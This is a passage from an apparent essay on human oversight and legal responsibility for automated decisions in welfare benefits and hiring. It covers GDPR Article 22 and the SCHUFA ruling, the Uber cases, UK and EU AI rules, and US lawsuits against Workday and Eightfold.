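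The argument is weaker for many benefit models because they don't learn while in use. France's family-benefit agency, for example, keeps its model unchanged for years. A fixed model can still be too complicated for anyone to explain a particular result. But the vendor in the example knew that the model made mistakes about loan repayments, so it could expect some people to lose benefits, even without predicting this woman's case. Matthias himself accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

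He also considers a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He writes that having an expert verify each diagnosis would solve the problem, but that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. The benefit agency claims to have both a machine that saves labour and a person who verifies every result. If the saving comes from giving that person four minutes instead of 20, the agency chose to create the lack of control.

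In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more moderately that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

For the wrongful stop, the argument against a responsibility gap is more convincing, since the manager, the agency and the vendor each knew or should have known enough to act. But an error can be blameless. If the vendor had tested the model thoroughly, and the caseworker had spent 20 minutes on the file and made a reasonable judgement about an ambiguous letter, the stop might still have been wrong, and nobody would deserve blame. The agency would still owe the woman an explanation and her money. Matthias notes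 that societies already spread the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance, so the victim need not pay even when nobody is to blame.

### Blaming the reviewer or the machine

Institutions can also blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

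At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. The operators made mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters. Early headlines blamed human error, and much of the coverage made the operators' mistakes seem like the whole explanation.

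Elish finds a similar problem in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, whether or not people can respond well in that time. If it meets the standard, only the pilot is left to blame. A contract for the benefit model could have the same effect if it required a caseworker to verify every proposal. The model would then meet its specification even when it was wrong, and every wrongful stop would count as the caseworker's error.

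The comparison has limits. Elish studied how the public assigns blame after widely reported accidents, not who is legally liable, and she does not claim that operators always take the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer faced lawsuits, and reports attributed the error to the computer. A benefits caseworker is also less visible than a pilot. She may never be named in the press, though she could still face discipline.

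Blame can also move in the opposite direction, from people to the machine. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham use the term "agency laundering" for cases where a person or organisation obscures its own responsibility by attributing a decision to an automated process. The benefits agency in the example would do this if it told the woman that "the system" had stopped her benefit, as if nobody had chosen the system or its settings. Cooper and colleagues repeat Nissenbaum's comparison with blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays a part in the death but has no intentions.

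An agency can use both evasions for the same decision. It might tell the claimant that the computer found undeclared earnings, then tell a court that an officer made the decision. But an agency can rely heavily on a model, or even make its decisions fully automatic, without laundering responsibility if it publishes its rate of wrongful stops, explains why it accepts that rate and answers for each mistake.

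### From caseworkers to system designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers moved discretion within large public agencies. Officials once met citizens and decided how to apply the rules to them. Later, much of their work was entering information on a screen and following its prompts. In the most automated agencies, few officials handle individual cases, and the people who turn legislation into software make many of the choices those officials once made.

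The caseworker in the example is at the middle stage. She can formally reject any proposal, but someone else has already decided how to classify transfers between relatives and whether the letter appears on the main screen. Before the new system, a caseworker might have read the letter and accepted it, though a harsher colleague might not have. Now the same design choice affects everyone whose family repays a loan.

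The advantage is that correcting one classification can prevent thousands of mistakes. But the woman cannot explain her situation to a designer whose name she doesn't know, and the designer may not realise that a technical choice has changed who gets benefits. The designer should therefore have to justify that choice to someone who can reject it. Otherwise, the caseworker who signs each decision has to answer for a choice the designer made.

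Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm and test their form of oversight before deployment, which places the burden on the institution rather than the caseworker. He also wants the public to be able to review the agency's reasons, and a democratic body to approve them before the agency adopts the system. In the example, the agency would have to test how well its caseworkers catch wrongful stops at four minutes a file. If they missed most of them, the agency could not count their review as a safeguard and would have to give them more time, change the system or abandon it.

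The main objection is that decisions made without scores may be no better. Amsterdam found bias in its own caseworkers' choices, and the reasons for a caseworker's suspicion can be harder to inspect than a model's weights. If agencies had to justify only new software, they might keep a worse process because it was old.

This objection justifies testing the existing process too, but not exempting the software from testing. The agency could give caseworkers the same past cases with and without the model's proposals, then compare wrongly stopped benefits, missed overpayments and differences between groups. If the model helped, meeting Green's requirement would give the agency evidence for using it. Democratic approval is a weaker protection, because a legislature that wants savings may approve a system that harms an unpopular group. Claimants would still need a court or another independent body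 that could overrule the agency.

### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

A reviewer can fairly take the blame for approving a mistake if four conditions hold:

| Condition | What it requires | The caseworker in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She can see the relevant evidence and knows the system's common mistakes | The letter was not on the main screen, and nobody told her about loan repayments |
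| Time | She can examine the evidence in every file she has to approve | She had a fifth of the time she needed |
| Power to depart | She can reject the proposal or send it for further checks | She could reject it |
| Protection | She will not suffer for a reasonable decision that slows the work or later proves wrong | Missing the target counted against her |

The first two conditions deal with ignorance and the last two with compulsion. An agency that lets staff override but punishes them for missing targets has met only one of the two conditions on compulsion. Protection should not cover carelessness, but it must cover a caseworker who reasonably clears a claim later found to be fraudulent.

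On these facts, the caseworker bears little blame for missing the letter. She would be at fault if she had read it, understood it and approved the stop anyway to meet her target. Pressure from her manager might reduce her blame, but she could not claim she didn't know what the letter said. She would also be at fault if she had 20 minutes for the case, the letter on her screen and no penalty for disagreeing, and still approved the stop without reading the file.

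A caseworker who knows she cannot check the files properly but says nothing falls between those cases. If the agency has a safe way to report the problem, she is at fault for not using it, even though she may not be at fault for any single mistake. If the last person who complained lost their job, the blame belongs mainly to those who made it dangerous to speak up.

Even when the caseworker is not to blame, she can still have a duty to explain what she did. The agency could make this easier by recording which documents she opened and letting her choose "approved without full review" instead of "approved". The woman would then have an accurate record for her appeal, and the manager could no longer treat the signature as proof that the caseworker had checked the case.

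## Legal tests of whether a person decided

European data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes without a person. If a caseworker's four-minute review before stopping a claimant's benefit counts as a human decision, those restrictions do not protect the claimant, even if the review did not affect the outcome. An agency could then avoid the restrictions by employing someone to approve every recommendation, unless courts and regulators examine what that person does.

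If the law treats the decision as made by a person, the woman could still appeal under benefit law, and the agency would still need accurate data and a lawful reason for using it. But she would lose the protections that apply only to automated decisions, including the right to have a person intervene.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 applies when three conditions hold together:

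- Someone or something makes a decision about a person.
- The decision is "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling. Profiling means evaluating a person by automated use of their data, for example to predict their reliability or their performance at work.
- The decision has a legal effect, such as ending a benefit, or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

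The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. An employer can therefore break it even if no applicant complains. The prohibition has three exceptions.

| Exception | Use in hiring and benefits |
|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | An employer may argue that it cannot read every application |
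| EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights | The likeliest basis for a benefit agency |
| The person has given explicit consent | Weak if refusing could cost the person a job or a benefit |

In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection regulators accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to produce a shortlist, which gives some support to the employer's argument. A company with 200 applications would find it harder to claim that it needs automation.

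An institution that relies on an exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the exception rests on a law, that law must provide these safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

Under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation also cannot escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. A person who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Under this reading, a decision that a person merely approves is still automated, but someone has to prove that the person did no more than approve it.

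### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as SCHUFA, after a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

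The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision. The CJEU answered in four steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad. It covers measures that significantly affect a person, and a calculated probability can be one.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling, so the "solely automated" condition was met.
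3. According to the German court, a bank that received too low a score refused the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.
4. A narrower reading would leave a gap. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would escape the rule, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

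The CJEU treats producing a score as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court looked at how SCHUFA made the score rather than whether a bank employee later signed a refusal, so a signature at the end of the process is much less useful as a defence.

SCHUFA then needed one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether Germany's law on credit scoring provided one, and noted that the German court had serious doubts.

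As the lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the judgment also means that the credit agency has to comply, not just the lender. The obligation will not reach every vendor of hiring software, because Article 22 binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. SCHUFA was a controller because it ran its scoring for its own purposes. A vendor that scores applications only on an employer's instructions is usually a "processor", which leaves the employer responsible. A vendor that adds its own data about applicants and reuses the results for its own ends would look more like SCHUFA.

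### A shortlist, a fraud flag and a priority score

One ranking can produce automated decisions about most applicants and human decisions about a few. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads only the 50 with the highest scores. The other 950 applicants are rejected on their scores alone. The recruiter's freedom to read further does not distinguish this case from SCHUFA, where the banks were free to lend to people with low scores but almost never did. If the recruiter rejects 42 of the 50 on her own judgement, a person made those decisions.

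It is unclear how SCHUFA applies to rankings. The judgment concerned a score that was too low for a bank, whereas an applicant's place in a queue depends on who else applied. An employer might therefore argue that the score only set the order, and that the competition and the recruiter's limited time excluded the applicant. A court that followed the CJEU's concern about gaps in protection would probably reject this argument, since the applicant is in the same position as someone who fell below a fixed threshold.

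With a fraud flag, the answer depends on whether the decision in question is to check a claim or to penalise the claimant. In the earlier example, the model selects all 2,000 claims for review, so it alone determines who is checked. Only 400 of those claims contain an error, so careful reviewers would penalise 400 people and clear 1,600, and the penalty would not depend strongly on the flag. The penalty would depend strongly on the flag if reviewers confirmed almost every one.

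Selection for a check could itself be a significant decision. The case for treating it as one is much stronger when an investigator visits someone's home, or a payment is suspended until the check is complete, than when the agency only compares records and the claimant never notices. The Dutch court in the SyRI case took a similar view of risk reports, but it was applying the European Convention on Human Rights. Even where Article 22 applies, a law may authorise the selection, and the GDPR's preamble expressly mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose of such laws.

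A priority score can determine the outcome without anyone recording a refusal. If a family is 300th in line for a council's support, nobody has turned it down, so the council may say it has made no decision. The CJEU's broad definition of a decision suggests that it has made one if the family loses its chance of a home or intensive support. If the score only moves a routine appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, the effect is probably too small to count.

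Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied SCHUFA to the country's jobseeker model and sent the case back to the lower court, which ruled for the employment service in 2025. That ruling rested on the advisers' power to decide, which cannot be enough by itself, since the banks in SCHUFA had it too. The employment service never made the model compulsory, so the courts had little evidence of how often advisers would have used that power.

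Nobody has said what share of cases makes reliance "strong". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved. Poland's job-centre staff changed 0.58% of profiles, and on that figure their reliance would probably count as strong. If the GDPR applied to Allegheny County's screeners, their reliance probably would not, because they declined to investigate about a third of the reports labelled "mandatory". It is harder to say whether a careful reviewer who rarely overrides an accurate model relies on it strongly.

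### What Uber had to show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal whom it accused of fraud, and said that staff in a specialist risk team had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the human role was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that anyone had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

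The ruling requires the company to prove what its reviewer did. A driver cannot know whether an employee spent half an hour or ten seconds on the evidence, but the company can keep records. A court can therefore reach different conclusions about two institutions with the same formal procedure if only one can describe what its staff did.

In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that software temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated the accounts of some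 drivers whose ratings stayed low.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate. It says it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe in 2021 because of low ratings, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report. That figure excludes the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which also stopped drivers earning through the app.

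### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

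| Question | EU | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are significant automated decisions allowed? | Only under one of three exceptions | Generally yes, with safeguards |
| What about sensitive data? | Strict additional conditions | Still prohibited unless strict conditions hold |
| What human role takes a decision outside the rule? | More than a token one, according to regulators | "Meaningful" involvement, according to the statute |
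| Can an earlier score be the decision? | Yes, if the recipient draws strongly on it | Less clear, since SCHUFA does not bind UK courts |
| Who can change the test? | Mainly courts and the EU legislature | Ministers too, by regulations that Parliament must approve |

Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The institution must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It can therefore admit that a decision is automated and still act lawfully. If it wrongly counts a token review as meaningful, it denies people both these safeguards and a human decision.

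The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated even if a reviewer had only two seconds to click "approve". Parliament used different words for employers and benefit agencies, which is a good argument for requiring their reviewers to do more than have a chance to intervene.

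In its draft guidance on the new words, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says the reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. The review must come before the decision takes effect. Checking a sample is not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either.

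This test is easier to apply to a shortlist than SCHUFA. A recruiter who reads 50 of 1,000 applications has no involvement in the other 950. Reviewing all 2,404 applications for the average pymetrics position at two minutes each would take about 80 hours of staff time. Many UK employers may find it cheaper to treat the first round of screening as automated and provide the safeguards. An employer in the EU would first need to qualify for an exception.

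The draft has two weaknesses. It says that a system which only applies a rule set by a person is not making its own decision, and gives the example of a shop that accepts only some payment cards. By that reasoning, a knockout question that rejects everyone who won't relocate might not count as a decision by the system, though it can end an application just as finally as a score. The draft also tells reviewers to consider the data behind the decision. In the case of the stopped benefit, that data did not include the loan letter, so a caseworker could check every figure the model used and still miss the evidence that proved it wrong.

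Many employers seem to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to the legal publisher Chambers. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that many of the employers had described their tools as decision support. Thirty employers are too few to estimate a national rate, but the finding fits the earlier evidence on how rankings work in practice.

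The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was still unfinished in November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists the guidance as forthcoming. Since 12 May the ICO has also had a duty to write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account where relevant. The code will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

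### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems by their intended use, so having a human reviewer at the end does not by itself remove the Act's protection. The "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III include targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In public services, they include assessing whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, and granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming them. The list clearly covers a shortlisting tool and a model that helps decide who qualifies for housing assistance. Coverage is less certain for a model that only selects benefit claims for checking, because an agency may argue that the check, not the model, assesses eligibility.

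Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is using the system.

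These duties are more specific than Article 22, but the European experiment on hiring and lending suggests that they do not guarantee a good reviewer. Article 26 does not mention time, either. One could argue that "support" includes a manageable caseload, and an agency is likely to face that argument if it gives a trained, fully authorised officer 120 files a day.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence the decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already completed, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and tasks that only prepare for an assessment. A parser that turns résumés into fields, or a program that sorts incoming documents by type, could qualify. The provider must document why its system qualifies.

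Under the Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Without this limit on the exemption, vendors could describe almost any score as preparation for a human decision, much as SCHUFA did. Software that predicts how well an applicant fits a job evaluates that person from their data, so it cannot use the exemption even if a recruiter reads every application. Whether simpler tools profile people is open to dispute. A search that finds every résumé containing the word "Spanish" may only retrieve documents, but one that ranks candidates by their apparent command of Spanish begins to evaluate them.

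Employers and agencies do not have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, an applicant or claimant in the EU who wants to challenge the lack of a real human decision has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

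### Evidence of a real decision

An institution that claims a person decided should be able to prove it from records made at the time. A job description that gives the reviewer authority to override the score is some evidence, but examples of overrides that managers accepted are better. Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the system without being penalised, and in 2019 the ICO wanted them to be confident of this, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). The ICO also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they made a genuine assessment.

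Review time is easy to check if the software records when a reviewer opens and closes a file. If a proper review takes 20 minutes but the log shows that half of an agency's refusals took less than two, the agency would need a good explanation, such as a missing document that settled the case at once. Averages can mislead because a few hour-long reviews by one officer can hide hundreds of instant approvals.

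The log should also show which documents the reviewer opened. For a shortlist, the employer needs to record which applications nobody opened, because its claim that a person decided is weakest for those.

Recorded reasons can show that a reviewer considered the particular case. "Risk score confirmed" only repeats the output, while "the £1,800 was a loan repayment, see her letter" shows that someone read the file and understood it. Reviewers should also write reasons when they agree with the system, because reasons for overrides don't show whether they considered the cases they approved. The institution should record the reasons before the decision takes effect and check for identical wording across files. If a language model drafts the reasons and the reviewer only accepts them, they are no better than a signature as evidence that the reviewer considered the case.

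## Liability of employers and vendors for hiring tools

US discrimination law has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. A rejected applicant usually has to show that a hiring procedure disadvantaged a protected group without a good enough reason. Whether a recruiter or a program made the final choice matters much less, so an employer can lose even if its recruiters read every application. Since 2024, a federal court in California has also let applicants pursue claims against the company that supplied the software.

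### How a disparate-impact claim works

An employer that rejects women because they are women discriminates intentionally. In a disparate-impact case, the employer applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule excludes one group more often than another. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the company had required a high-school diploma and a general intelligence test for jobs in which neither was significantly related to performance. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers.

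Congress wrote the claim into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The applicant shows that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
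3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.6. The women show that the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, and that this accounts for the difference. The employer produces records showing that people with recent experience make fewer mistakes on the job. The women reply that a short skills test predicts mistakes just as well and would recommend 270 of them. The women win if the evidence supports them and the employer still refuses to switch to the test.

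The first step is harder with a trained model because possibly nobody knows which feature caused the gap. Title VII allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated, so applicants might challenge the score itself. They would still have to separate the score's effect from the effects of the knockout questions and the recruiters' choices. At the second step, the employer must justify a score that its vendor might not be able to explain fully.

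Applicants who win a disparate-impact case under Title VII can get back pay and an order to change the practice, but not damages for distress. Age claims fall under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over. An employer can defeat a disparate-impact claim under the ADEA by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity under Title VII. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact age claims, but their rulings do not bind courts in California.

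### The employer that set an age limit

In the best-known settlement over automated hiring, iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants without admitting wrongdoing. The EEOC had sued the company because its software allegedly rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, according to Mondaq's *A New Storm For Employers May Be Forming In The California Sunshine*. One applicant noticed when she reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview.

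The alleged rule in this case was a fixed threshold on date of birth, although commentators often call it the first AI hiring case. The EEOC did not need statistics to show that such a rule treats people differently by age. A model that marked down long careers could exclude many of the same applicants without an explicit age limit, and those applicants would then need the evidence required for a disparate-impact claim.

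Title VII applies to the practices an employer uses, whoever designed them, so an employer can be liable for a hiring tool it bought from a vendor. In 2023 the EEOC warned that an employer could be liable even if the vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool had no adverse impact. The agency removed that guidance from its website in January 2025, but the employer's duty comes from the statute.

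### When a vendor becomes the employer's agent

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023, rather than the more than 100 employers that had rejected him. The federal statutes mainly bind employers, employment agencies and unions, so he had to explain why they covered Workday. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it. The EEOC then supported him with a brief arguing that Workday functions as an employment agency because it rejects or advances candidates before referring them to employers, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

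In July 2024 Judge Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as an agent of its customers. Title VII defines an employment agency as a business that regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, and she did not think the complaint described one. But the statute's definition of an employer includes the employer's agents. She found it plausible, as Mobley alleged, that Workday's customers had delegated a traditional hiring function to its software, including rejecting applicants. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and let his disparate impact claims proceed, as The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports.

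The judge's comparison with a spreadsheet shows the limit of this theory. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview those above a cut-off, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable as an agent. The same would apply if Workday only carried out a rule its customer had chosen. Mobley's claim could proceed because he alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

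Workday objects that an agent acts on someone's behalf, whereas its customers choose whether to switch the tools on and whom to hire. If the ruling is read broadly, a company that sells a paper aptitude test might also become an agent. The case for vendor liability is that, without it, the company that understands the model best, and could correct it for every customer at once, would have no duty to the people it scores. The judge's distinction between advising on a decision and carrying out an instruction seems reasonable, but it will be hard to apply to a tool that each customer has configured differently.

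### How the case grew

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily approved a nationwide collective for the age claim against Workday. The test at this stage was lenient, and approval meant only that potential members would receive notice of the case. Each would have to opt in to join. Workday argued that the plaintiffs had not met the minimum qualifications for every job and had sometimes got interviews. Judge Lin held that these differences did not prevent a collective, because all the members raised the question of whether Workday's AI had a disparate impact on people over 40.

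The order also defined the injury broadly. Applicants who want a court to stop the practice have to show only that they competed on unequal terms and intend to apply again, not that they would have got the job. Qualifications may matter later, when a court decides who should receive money. People had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

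On 22 June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain the ruling's two main points:

- The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. State law can therefore cover that conduct even when the applicant lives elsewhere.
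- Workday's liability does not depend on its customers' liability. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent answers directly for its own part in activities that the act regulates.

According to ITPro, Workday had objected that California law should not govern how a Texas employer treats a Texas applicant for work in Texas. The objection has some force, since that employer may never have expected California's rules to affect its hiring. But the ruling concerns what Workday does in California, and a vendor should expect the law of its home state to apply to it.

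The judge also let one plaintiff argue that the tools use medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for disability. She removed a new claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable for screening its own job candidates, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them. She did not decide whether either had merit.

### The argument over group claims

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. A certified class can cover people who have never heard of the case, whereas the existing age collective covers only those who joined. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the plaintiffs argued individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic.

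The plaintiffs' motion relies heavily on statistics. Lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that represents employers, say in the firm's podcast that the plaintiffs' experts found disparities of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. A standard deviation measures how far a result lies from what chance would usually produce. US courts tend to take notice at about two or three, and chance cannot explain gaps as large as those the experts reported.

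However, the figures do not show how large the gaps are. Suppose a tool assessed 500,000 people in each of two groups and recommended 10% of one and 9% of the other. The gap would be about 17 standard deviations, but the impact ratio would be 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule. The plaintiffs also cite rejections at night and at weekends as signs of automation. This evidence is weaker because not every automatic rejection involves AI.

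Workday replied on 10 November 2026 with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking the judge to break up the age collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", Bot Mutiny reports. According to a Reuters report carried in French by Boursorama, Workday also says that most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match. Its main points are:

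| Workday's argument | Why it matters | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers switch on and configure three different tools | There may be no single practice to judge | The court can examine each tool separately and compare its grades across many employers |
| The data contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age | The age claim has no measured disparity | Graduation dates or years of experience can give a rough estimate of age |
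| The expert gave no opinion on causation | A disparity alone does not satisfy the first step | Other evidence may connect low grades to rejections |
| The plaintiffs report the same outcomes from employers with and without the features | The tools may have made no difference | A few people's experiences cannot show the average effect on millions |

The missing ages are probably the most immediate threat to the claims of the 15,000 people in the collective. They can give their own ages, but to show a disparity their lawyers also need to know how younger applicants fared. In 2025 Judge Lin suggested using graduation dates to identify people who should receive notice, but ages estimated that way may be too rough to prove discrimination.

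The argument that employers configure Workday's tools could expose those employers to liability. If a low grade resulted from settings the employer chose, the employer looks more responsible and Workday looks more like a company that makes spreadsheet software. If the grades came mainly from Workday's model, the plaintiffs have a better case for treating all the applicants as a group.

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove and whom they may notify. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she refuses to certify the classes and breaks up the collective, the named plaintiffs could pursue their own claims, but most of the others would have to sue separately or give up.

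### A match score as a consumer report

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, the other prominent case against a vendor, two applicants allege that Eightfold's match score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. This claim does not require them to prove bias. The act covers credit files and also reports about a person's characteristics that a company supplies to employers for hiring decisions.

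If the act applies, an employer must tell the applicant about the report and get written permission before ordering it. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The reporting company must follow reasonable procedures to make the report accurate and must investigate disputed information. Kistler and her co-plaintiff say they received none of these protections from Eightfold. A person wrongly marked as lacking a qualification could use these protections to correct the mistake. A discrimination claim would help only if the mistake was connected to a protected trait.

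The act provides $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, according to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*. One violation for each of 100,000 applicants would total $10 million to $100 million, even if the scores were accurate and fair to every group.

Eightfold denies the allegations. Its spokesman told Reuters that the platform uses only information that candidates provide or employers share, and does not collect data from social media (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that supplying software that stores an employer's data does not make a company a reporting agency, and that legislators should decide on any new duties.

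The National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) suggests that another defence may rest on the act's exemption for information based only on dealings between the person and whoever makes the report. That defence seems to suit an employer describing its own applicants better than a vendor scoring other companies' applicants.

Whether Eightfold counts as a reporting agency depends largely on where the data about each applicant came from. Eightfold says its models draw on more than a billion professional profiles, but using those profiles to train a model is different from adding outside information to one applicant's file. If the company did add such information, it would resemble a background-check firm. Even if it didn't, the plaintiffs can still argue that scoring an application amounts to "evaluating" consumer information, which the act's definition of a reporting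 agency also covers. Vendors would reply that, on this reading, almost any company whose software assesses people for a client could count as a reporting agency.

In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, issued guidance that supported the plaintiffs' reading, but withdrew that guidance under the Trump administration. The case is in a California state court. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the main legal question as open on 1 October, and no ruling on a motion to dismiss has been reported since.

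### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement and to reassess pending investigations and lawsuits that rely on the theory, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The order cannot repeal Title VII, but it can change which cases the government brings. The Justice Department and the EEOC have since stopped relying on the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An applicant whose only evidence is a statistical disparity will now usually need a private lawyer.

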